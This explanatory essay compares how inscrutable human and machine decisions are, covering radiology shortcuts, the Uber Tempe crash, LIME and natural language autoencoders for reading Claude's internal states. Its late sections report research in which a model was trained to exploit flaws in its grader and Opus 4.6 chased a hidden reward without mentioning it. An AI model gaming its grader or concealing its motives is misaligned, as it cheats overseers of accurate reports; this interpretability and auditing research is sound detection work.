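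The gorilla had no medical meaning, and the radiologists had been looking for something else. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. They think the analysts had learned to filter out details irrelevant to the match. The same habit could harm a patient if the unexpected object is a disease. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identified five radiology studies of inattentional blindness, some of which used findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. It also notes that radiologists who have found one abnormality may be less likely to notice another.

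### Networks that recognised the hospital

Networks make a different kind of mistake. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured accuracy as in the North Carolina bail study, by how often a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. A network trained on X-rays from both places was 93.1% accurate on new X-rays from those places, but 81.5% accurate on X-rays from a third hospital group, in Indiana.

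The likely reason is that the network had learned to tell the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. An invented example shows how much a program can gain from such a difference. Hospital A has 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B has 1,000, 10 of them with pneumonia. A program that recognises only the hospital, and nothing about the lungs, gives every X-ray from A a high score and every X-ray from B a low one. If someone picks one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, the first has a 97% chance of coming from A (300 of 310) and the second a 59% chance of coming from B (990 of 1,690). Both happen in 57% of pairs, and the program ranks those correctly. In another 42%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so their scores tie and a coin toss would get half of them right. The program's accuracy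 on this measure is therefore 57 + 21 = 78%.

Ranking the real X-rays by hospital alone gave an accuracy of 86.1%. Within a single hospital, where this shortcut is useless, the network's accuracy was only 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at the NIH.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation with training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network was right 73.9% of the time on X-rays from those two hospitals and 73.2% of the time on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was right 89.9% of the time at the two hospitals and 64.1% in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network was using the difference between hospitals.

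Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. A map of the areas that influenced it most highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because many other parts of the image also identified it. The researchers divided each image into 49 squares, and in a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network also distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error in 6,254 X-rays. The researchers found a likely reason only when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

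Networks for detecting COVID-19 had similar problems. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that the networks were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources but poor on X-rays from new ones, because they could pick up differences in the machines or in how patients were positioned. *Impact of retraining and data partitions* describes a model that detected whether patients were lying down, which sicker patients are more likely to do, instead of whether they had the disease. Newer networks may work better at unfamiliar hospitals, but a hospital cannot know this without testing them.

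A radiologist may reasonably take the setting into account and suspect pneumonia more readily in a patient who is too ill to leave the ward. The danger is that nobody knows the network has already allowed for the setting. If the man's doctor then raises the 70% because he is on a ward, she will count the same fact twice.

### Race in an X-ray

A radiologist can see a metal token in a scan, even though she would not list it as a sign of pneumonia. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which experts generally cannot see in a scan. On the same measure of accuracy, the networks scored 91% to 99% for X-rays, 87% to 96% for chest CT scans and 81% for mammograms.

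The researchers then tried to find out how the networks predicted race. Differences in build did not explain the result, because body-mass index alone predicted race with an accuracy of 55%, barely better than guessing. The patients' diagnoses reached at most 61%, as did age and breast density together. Even a model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 65%. The networks still worked after the researchers had removed the information about bone density, and one ninth of an X-ray was usually enough. They also worked on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognisable. In two of the collections, all the patients were X-rayed in the same places by the same process, so the networks were probably not just recognising the hospital.

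In other studies, networks predicted race less accurately. Gichoya and colleagues mention one study of 1,296 chest X-rays in which accuracy was only 66%. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that these networks inferred race from other characteristics that often differ between racial groups in large populations. Whether a network can detect race directly, rather than through such characteristics, may therefore depend on the type of scan.

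This evidence shows that a network trained to find pneumonia might use race, and that a radiologist who checked its work could not tell by looking at the image. It does not show that such a network does use race. The problem is harder to deal with than the judges' apparent reaction to untidy defendants, because anyone can see untidiness in a photograph, but nobody has yet identified what in an X-ray allows a network to predict a patient's race.

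A hospital can still discover the harm by comparing results for different groups, as auditors of other models do. Gichoya and colleagues cite research that made this comparison for networks given only chest X-rays. The networks wrongly classified black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients.

### What the patient can find out

The hospital could record the radiologist's eye movements or print all 6,963,081 weights of a network like the one Zech and colleagues used. The man with the cough would still not learn from either record why his X-ray was classified as pneumonia.

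The radiologist's stated reason is easier to test than a loan officer's. If she says she based her reading on the white patch, the hospital can erase the patch from a copy of the X-ray and slip the copy in among her other scans a few months later. The gorilla experiment used much the same method. The hospital can test the network in an afternoon by covering the patch and then the metal token. The network is still easier to test, because the radiologist might remember the earlier X-ray and the hospital can try a thousand variations on the network. But the difference between person and machine is smaller here than for bail or loans.

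The radiologist's reason is also a better guide to future decisions, at least at another hospital, where she would presumably look for the same kind of patch. A network that relies on the first hospital's habits may fail there without warning. Her reason also makes the diagnosis easier to challenge, since a second radiologist can examine the same part of the lung and disagree. Given only a probability of 70%, the second radiologist wouldn't know where to look.

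If the radiologist has missed something, her report will not mention it, so the patient has no reason to suspect a mistake. A network that reads the X-ray separately may catch what she missed, even if it offers no explanation.

### How well people think they understand a radiologist

*The Human Black-Box*, by Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, suggests that patients rarely ask a radiologist how she reads a scan partly because they believe they already know. In three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online, respondents read about either a person or an algorithm doing the same job. A radiologist looked for osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joints, in MRI scans. A judge assessed whether prisoners would reoffend if released on parole, and a recruiter evaluated job applicants' video interviews. The algorithm in the parole version was COMPAS, the program used in the Loomis case.

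The respondents rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them first had to explain the process in detail and write "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

| Who makes the decision | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm that reads scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |
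| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| COMPAS | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm that assesses interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |

Each figure comes from a different group of about 100 people, so the table doesn't show anyone changing their mind. But the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, and those who had to explain first claimed less understanding, by 1.75 points for the radiologist and only 0.56 for the algorithm that read scans. Psychologists already knew that people overestimate how well they understand mechanical devices and public policies until they have to explain them. Bonezzi and colleagues found that people also do this with decisions, and more so when a human makes them.

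They think the cause is partly projection. People imagine how they would make the decision and assume that another person would make it in the same way, but they are less inclined to assume this about an algorithm. To test the idea, the researchers told some of 400 people that it is easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and others that it is very difficult. As intended, the first group felt they had a better understanding of how they would judge this themselves. Everyone then rated their understanding of how a judge or an algorithm would do it, before and after trying to explain the process. The rating for the judge fell by 1.38 points in the group told the task was easy, compared with 0.48 in the other group. The rating for the algorithm fell by 0.72 in the first group and 0.91 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. People's ratings of their own understanding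 also correlated more strongly with their first ratings for the judge (0.76) than with those for the algorithm (0.48).

In another experiment, some respondents first described how they differed from a radiologist. When they then tried to explain the radiologist's work, their ratings fell by only 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 for respondents who had not done this exercise. The exercise made no reliable difference for the algorithm. People who have just considered how they differ from a radiologist are apparently less likely to assume that they know how she reads a scan.

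Another experiment, on recruiters, linked the illusion to greater trust in human decisions. But Bonezzi and colleagues point out that projection could also make people trust an algorithm more. Someone who would favour applicants of their own sex may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so prefer the algorithm.

These experiments are good evidence that members of the public overrate their grasp of human decisions. They do not show that the radiologist and the algorithm are equally opaque, although Bonezzi and colleagues describe both as black boxes. The ratings measure how well people feel they understand, and the respondents were neither radiologists nor engineers. They might also have given a low rating to their understanding of a car's gearbox, which a mechanic can explain. The researchers also acknowledge that their respondents had no information about how either decision-maker worked.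 A patient who has a radiologist's report does have some information about how the radiologist reached the decision.

The findings do weaken one common argument for a double standard, which is that a doctor's decision feels easier to understand than a network's. That feeling is poor evidence that the decision is easier to understand.

### Trust without understanding

Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society may suffer if it holds accurate but inscrutable algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate people. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, replies that this depends on the algorithm being more accurate, which someone has to demonstrate for each kind of decision. She suggests that people accept a judge's decisions partly because becoming a judge takes a long and competitive career, and that a good track record could earn an algorithm similar trust.

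People have trusted paracetamol for decades, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use this example to argue that such trust depends mostly on clinical trials and on the institutions that test and approve drugs. They cite a 2019 article by London on accuracy and explainability in medicine. By the same reasoning, a hospital considering a network should ask for evidence that it works and worry less about how it does so.

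The pneumonia networks show how rigorous that evidence has to be. A hospital group that tested the network only on its own X-rays would have measured an accuracy of 93% and had no reason to doubt it. Testing at other hospitals would have exposed the problem, but it can miss shortcuts that work everywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that a network for detecting a collapsed lung may learn to recognise the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Because such tubes are a common treatment, the network could do well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in a newly arrived emergency patient who has no tube yet. A trial with enough untreated patients would reveal this, but someone would first have to suspect that the network relies on the tube. Explanations are therefore useful even to people who care only about accuracy, because they suggest what to test.

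A network's results are also less likely than a drug's to carry over to a new hospital, because a drug is the same everywhere but the images a network reads vary with the scanner and the technicians who use it. A hospital that replaces its scanners may have to test its network again, even though the network hasn't changed.

### Justifying the result instead

Babic and colleagues would trust a model that nobody can explain only if it is reliable and its results are also justifiable, meaning that people can give good moral reasons for the benefits and harms of using it. These reasons do not have to explain how the model reached its results.

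Babic and colleagues illustrate this with a queue for kidney transplants. A model gives the first 50 places to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, a black patient, is in 57th place. They argue that a technical account of the inputs that lowered his position would not give him what he is owed. He needs to know whether his place is right, given such things as his need for a kidney and the chance that the transplant will succeed. They add that transparency does not make a rule acceptable. If a simple and otherwise fair formula openly reduced the chances of anyone who drove a red sports car, people would trust it less once they understood it.

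This approach suits the kidney queue better than the X-ray. Tom's place depends partly on moral choices that people can debate without examining the model. Whether the man with the cough has pneumonia is a question of fact, so an answer needs evidence. If the radiologist can see the white patch, she has evidence for the diagnosis however the network arrived at 70%. If she sees nothing, the network may have responded to a sign of disease too faint for people to notice, or to the metal token. Its record of accuracy is then the only justification available. Justification therefore adds least where a network could be most valuable, in detecting what doctors cannot.

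Even decisions about who gets treatment sometimes require investigating causes. Babic and colleagues imagine a flu outbreak in which a hospital's policy is to treat the sickest patients first, and black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused. They say the policy may be defensible if the white patients are sicker, but perhaps not if illness is harder to identify in black patients. Finding out which is true requires learning what the model's decisions depend on, or at least examining the patients who were refused.

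### Whether an approximate explanation helps

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that hospitals should keep using explanations even if these only approximate what a network does. One common kind is a coloured overlay marking the areas of a scan that most influenced the result. Babic and other critics have called such explanations "fool's gold". Cynthia Rudin objects that an overlay shows only where the network is looking. The eye tracker had the same limitation when it recorded radiologists looking at the gorilla.

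Hatherley and colleagues reply, as Zerilli and colleagues did, that people rely on human explanations with the same fault. They also cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used a network to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they had an overlay as well as the network's result. Experts who were given explanations were more likely to follow the network when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

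Hatherley and colleagues, however, report research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's answer uncritically, and a study in which people and a machine working together did worse with explanations than without them. They suggest that software could make doctors record their own judgment before seeing the network's. Like a judge's provisional sentence, this record would show whether the network had changed the doctor's mind.

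A radiologist's explanation differs from the network's overlay because it gives her colleagues evidence they can check. When she points to a white patch, they can confirm that it is there and that such patches are a sign of pneumonia. Her explanation would be just as useful to them if she had found the patch by luck. The overlay only marks an area, and a radiologist has to examine that area before anyone knows whether it contains evidence of disease.

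Used this way, the overlay can help to justify a diagnosis without explaining the network completely or exactly. If it marks the base of the man's left lung and the radiologist finds the patch there, she can show him and his doctor what she found. If it marks the corner with the metal token, she has good reason to disregard the 70%. If it marks lung that looks normal to her, she should tell them that she can't see any pneumonia and that the case for treating him depends on the network's past accuracy. He would then need to know whether anyone had tested the network on patients like him at a hospital not involved in its training.

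## Do special diagnostic tools make a machine easier or harder to question?

A patient can ask a radiologist what she saw on his X-ray, and she will answer in words he knows. To find out what a neural network responded to, somebody at the hospital has to cover parts of the image, run the network again and work out what the new scores mean. A critic can therefore accept that human and machine decisions both have hidden causes and still think the machine is harder to question.

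The argument is that needing special tools makes a model harder to question than a person. Anyone can question a person in ordinary language, for free and without permission, but few people know how to use the tools for questioning a model, and the model's owner decides who may use them. The results need interpreting and may be wrong in ways that only another specialist would notice, so an applicant who could not understand the model has to trust a tool that she cannot understand either.

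Cofone and Strandburg think an organisation that makes decisions about people should not be the one to decide what to disclose. They treat it as an agent of the public that also has interests of its own, and it may gain by hiding a careless or biased system. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) question the tools' reliability in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They point out that explanation tools usually rely on a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, the original would be easy to understand and nobody would need the tool. They conclude that either the second model is unfaithful or nobody knows whether it is faithful. They accept that such tools help developers find faults, but object to giving users the output as an explanation.

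Unlike most tools, a conversation can also adapt to the person asking. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021. Systems that adapted to the user's responses did most to help people understand, but few worked that way. The letting officer adapts without trying. If she says that the applicant's income was low, the applicant can ask how low, whether a bonus counted and what would have been enough.

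*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, argues that a model is easier to question than a person because an investigator can copy it, rerun it with one input changed and keep a full record of what it did. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers know every weight in a network, can repeat an experiment exactly and can alter the network at any point, but still don't understand the network as a whole.

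Some of these tests hardly need a special tool. A clerk at the second housing association could delete the missed payment from the applicant's file and run the program again. Reading a network's internal states takes specialists and a lot of computing power, so the argument from special tools is much stronger against such methods than against a simple rerun.

### What investigators recovered in Tempe

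On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had to examine both the software and the operator, because both had failed to react to Herzberg.

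The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the software's classifications of Herzberg and its predictions of her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
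| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

Investigators could work out why the car kept going from this record and the design of the software. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it did not use the object's earlier positions, so it treated Herzberg, who was walking across the road, as a stationary object that had just appeared. When it classified an object as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that the object would follow its lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

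By then it was too late for the car to stop within its software's braking limits. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If a situation called for more, it held back its planned braking for one second. If it still could not prevent the collision within those limits, it sounded an alarm, slowed the car gradually and left any hard braking to the operator.

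The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second, and would have needed about 42 metres to stop within the limits. It was less than 30 metres from Herzberg when the software first placed her in the car's path. But it was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, so a correct prediction then could have saved her.

Investigators could not draw up a similar table for the operator's thoughts. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a camera inside the car recorded her looking down for an extended period towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and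 found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The most precise evidence about her also came from instruments. The camera recorded where she looked, but not what she noticed or how far she trusted the car. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", an inference from how people generally behave when a machine seems to be working well. She could be asked, but she would be reconstructing a few seconds from memory and would have a strong interest in how her answer sounded.

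The car's record had gaps too. It listed the software's classifications without the reasons for them, so investigators could not learn from it why the software had classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, or why engineers had written the rules as they did. They learned the purpose of the one-second delay from Uber, which said it was worried about false alarms and needless violent manoeuvres. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators. Fortune reports that the company had cut back to a single operator in each car less than five months before the crash. Investigators have to ask people and read company documents to understand a choice like that, however good their tools for examining software are.

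The investigation also depended on the car's owner, Uber, which supplied both the summary of the car's data and a playback of what its sensors had recorded. The group responsible for the automation report consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and an adviser from Volvo, which built the car. This arrangement isn't evidence that anyone distorted the findings, and Uber's engineers were probably best able to read Uber's data. But few private claimants could get as much help from a company they were blaming.

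Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Engineers can test such a claim by running recorded data through the new software, but they can't rerun those seconds with the operator's phone switched off. In this case, however, Uber was making the claim about its own software.

### How LIME explains one refusal

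People could read the car's record because Uber's engineers had chosen its categories. A network trained on tenancy files may have no such categories. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the tool that revealed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow, doesn't need them. It tests how the network treats files similar to the one in question, without examining the inside of the network.

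Suppose that a housing association's network gives the applicant an 80% chance of falling into arrears. Her file has two weak points, a low income and a missed payment. LIME then works as follows:

1. It makes altered copies of her file, with one or both weak points removed.
2. It runs each copy through the network and records the result.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles her real file.
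4. It fits a simple sum to the results, taking most care to match the copies with large weights.
5. It presents the numbers in that sum as the explanation.

With two weak points, there are only four versions of the file. The results and weights here are invented.

| Version of the file | Network's estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Her real file | 80% | 1 |
| Missed payment removed | 80% | 0.5 |
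| Low income removed | 80% | 0.5 |
| Both removed | 10% | 0.1 |

In step 4, LIME looks for the simple sum that makes this total as small as possible:

total = sum over all versions of weight × (network's estimate − simple sum's estimate)²

LIME also adds a penalty for complicated explanations, which makes no difference with so few factors. The best fit is

estimate = 56.7 + 14 × (low income) + 14 × (missed payment)

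where each factor counts as 1 if it is in the file and 0 if it is not. LIME would therefore report that each weak point raised the estimate by 14 percentage points.

Another tool might remove one factor at a time and report how far the estimate falls. It would give the low income and the missed payment a score of 0 each, because either one alone keeps the estimate at 80%. A third tool might average a factor's effect with and without the other factor present. Removing the low income lowers the estimate by 0 points if the missed payment is still there and by 70 if it isn't, so the low income would score 35.

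The three tools give 0, 14 and 35 for the same factor in the same file because they measure different things, and the arithmetic is correct in each case. The score of 0 correctly shows that fixing one problem will not help the applicant. The scores of 35 split the 70-point difference between her file and a clean one. LIME's 14 depends on weights that somebody chose, and would have been 35 if all four versions had been weighted equally. In practice, LIME usually alters many copies of the file at random, so two runs can give different scores.

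This example supports the argument from special tools. An association that wanted to play down the missed payment could pick the tool that gives it a score of 0, and the applicant would need an expert to notice. But the association could also tell her that, in the four runs, either problem alone was enough for a refusal and she passed only when neither was present. That explanation is more complete and easier to understand than any of the scores.

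The example also weakens the dilemma that Afroogh and colleagues pose. LIME's simple sum predicts a 57% chance of arrears for a clean file, while the network gives 10%. Anyone who compares the two can see that the explanation is unfaithful there, so its faithfulness need not remain unknown. With more factors, however, nobody can run every version. Twenty yes-or-no factors already produce more than a million combinations. An association with a file that long needs a summary, so its choice of tool matters.

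### Turning internal states into sentences

Reruns show which inputs change a decision, but not what happens between input and decision. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a network's internal workings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal pattern that seemed to stand for Texas. When the researchers suppressed that pattern and put in one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This supports their reading of the pattern, because the swap should have failed if they had misread it.

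This is a good test, but the researchers first had to train a substitute network that imitated the model and was easier to read. Tracing the steps then took a great deal of human work for each question.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, produces descriptions in ordinary English much faster. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). While a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or piece of a word. The tool consists of two more language models, which start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor then estimates the original numbers from those passages alone.

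The researchers first have another Claude model read pieces of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They train both the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these guesses, because without this the verbaliser writes nonsense. In the main stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor recover the numbers more accurately. The reconstructor learns from its errors at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its earlier style, so it does not drift into a private code.

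The researchers measure success by comparing the reconstruction with a crude guess that always gives the average activation:

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of the crude guess)

If the crude guess has an error of 10 and the reconstruction has an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The tool's descriptions can lead researchers to causes they might not have guessed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker long before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched for and found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. In another test, researchers secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system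 that graded it. An automated investigator using the new tool could discover this without access to the training data.

The tool requires a lot of computation. Training it for a mid-sized open model took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips. It writes about 500 tokens, or pieces of words, for every activation, so applying it to a whole text becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. The descriptions also contain many false statements. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible for Opus 4.6, but only 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods.

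### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that the score measures the wrong thing for anyone who wants an explanation. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that an internal state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to recreate the numbers. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, so a false claim can score as well as a true one.

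Suppose the third housing association applies the tool to the language model that refused the applicant. The description mentions a missed loan payment and gives it as the reason for the refusal. A high score is evidence that the state has something to do with missed payments, but the model may still have refused her because of her postcode.

Šekrst and Geld offer an argument but no new experiment. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides some evidence for their view. The researchers trained two versions of the tool on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal guesses about the texts and the other from guesses Claude had deliberately made false. The version that started from false guesses scored 0.68, almost as high as the other's 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even the normal version's claims were plausible only 7.6% of the time.

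Both versions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of what it needed. A version that wrote only about the end of the text scored 0.67. Results may differ for larger models, since the tool for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims. The experiment is strong evidence that a good score does not guarantee a true description. But it checked only claims about the text, which a reader can verify, so it does not measure how often descriptions of the model's reasons are false.

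Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have better evidence than the score alone. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its background instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the tool's descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The researchers took this as evidence that the description had captured a belief behind the model's choice.

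Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that it must be a belief. It could also be a record of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain answers, and either might respond to the edit in the same way. Their objection to the word "belief" is fair, but it matters less to the applicant, who wants to know whether the missed payment made a difference, whatever the state is called. A similar edit, meant to make the model rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", worked only about half the time, so a single edit would not settle her case.

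They worry more that such checks are missing where people most want the tool. If researchers suspect a model of concealing an aim, they have no independent record of the aim to compare with the description. The tenancy decision is easier to check, because staff can rerun the file. Šekrst and Geld propose that users separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains it, test a sample of the explanations by altering the model, and publish the error rate for claims that they can check. For an audit, they would accept an explanation only after it had passed such a test.

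The tool's sentences are easy to misuse because they are easy to read. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an announcement for general readers, presents the tool as a way to understand what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator who reads such claims will treat a description as testimony, or take the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence. The argument from special tools is most convincing here, because a layperson can read a whole description without knowing which parts anyone has checked.

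Other methods for studying the inside of a network have not closed the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this an "interpretability gap" and says it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. It also proposes a common framework for judging claims about a model's internal workings, and lists false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding among the risks. As of late 2026, researchers can answer some narrow questions about a large model and test the answers, but they cannot give a complete account of an ordinary decision.

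### Instruments for studying people

Researchers use special tools on people too. They needed experiments to catch the shoppers' mistake about the stockings, eye tracking to learn that radiologists had looked at the gorilla, and statistics on thousands of cases to find patterns in judges' decisions.

Šekrst and Geld describe a 1970s experiment on a patient whose brain halves had been surgically separated. Researchers showed a chicken claw to the half that controls speech and a snowy scene to the other half, then asked the patient to point to matching pictures. One hand chose a chicken and the other a shovel. When asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The explanation was in plain language and made sense, so a listener who didn't know what each half had seen would have had no reason to doubt it.

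An ordinary question can also change the thinking it is meant to reveal. Šekrst and Geld cite a review of 94 studies by Fox and colleagues, which found that people who only thought aloud during a task were, on average, about as accurate as people who worked in silence. Performance did change when researchers asked people to describe or explain their thinking. An association that made its officers explain each decision while making it might therefore get different decisions. Training a language model to explain its answers can have a similar effect.

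Anyone with access to a language model can now ask it for its reasons in ordinary words, as they would ask a person, and either answer may be wrong. A serious investigation of either one needs special tools, which usually work better on the model because an investigator can repeat its decision. The argument that models are harder to question because they need special tools therefore compares the easiest way of questioning a person with the hardest way of questioning a model. The argument is still right about access, because the applicant can telephone the officer without anyone's permission but can't run the model unless its owner lets her.

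### Who can use the tools

Access to a model's internal states is even more restricted than access to its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished tools for several open models, and outsiders used that code for the experiment with false guesses. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with Claude unless the company provides Claude's internal states. The researchers report that the experiment with odd and even numbers could not even be repeated through Claude's public service, because the behaviour depended on small technical settings. An outsider who doubts that result has to trust Anthropic or study another model.

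For the decision subject, a model is usually harder to question than an officer. The officer's answer may be false, but the applicant gets one, and she may persuade the officer to reconsider. LIME doesn't help her. A web page where she could change the entries in her own file and see the result would help her much more. The association could limit the page to a few changes, so that a competitor would learn little from it.

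A **court** can compel the officer to answer and the owner to hand over the model, so the difference in access is smaller. Once an expert can examine the model, it is easier to question than the officer, if the owner has kept the version that made the decision and the data it received. If the association has since retrained the model and kept no copy, rerunning the file tests a different model. Judges may also face two experts whose tools give a missed payment scores of 0 and 35. They should ask each expert what the tool measures before deciding whom to believe. Federal law also bars the use of the NTSB's final report in a civil claim for damages, so a court hearing such a claim after a crash like the one in Tempe would have to establish the facts from other evidence.

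An auditor gains most from the machine, because she can change one entry in every file and count how many decisions change. With human officers, she has only their past decisions and their explanations of them. But she needs to choose the files herself, because an owner who selects the test cases can leave out the ones that would reveal problems.

The **developer** can use every tool described here without asking permission. Anthropic's researchers traced the Russian replies to faulty training data in their own records, which no user could have searched. But a developer also has the most to lose from an embarrassing result, and can decide which tests to run and which findings to publish. An outside auditor should therefore be able to repeat the developer's tests on the same version of the model and add tests the developer did not choose.
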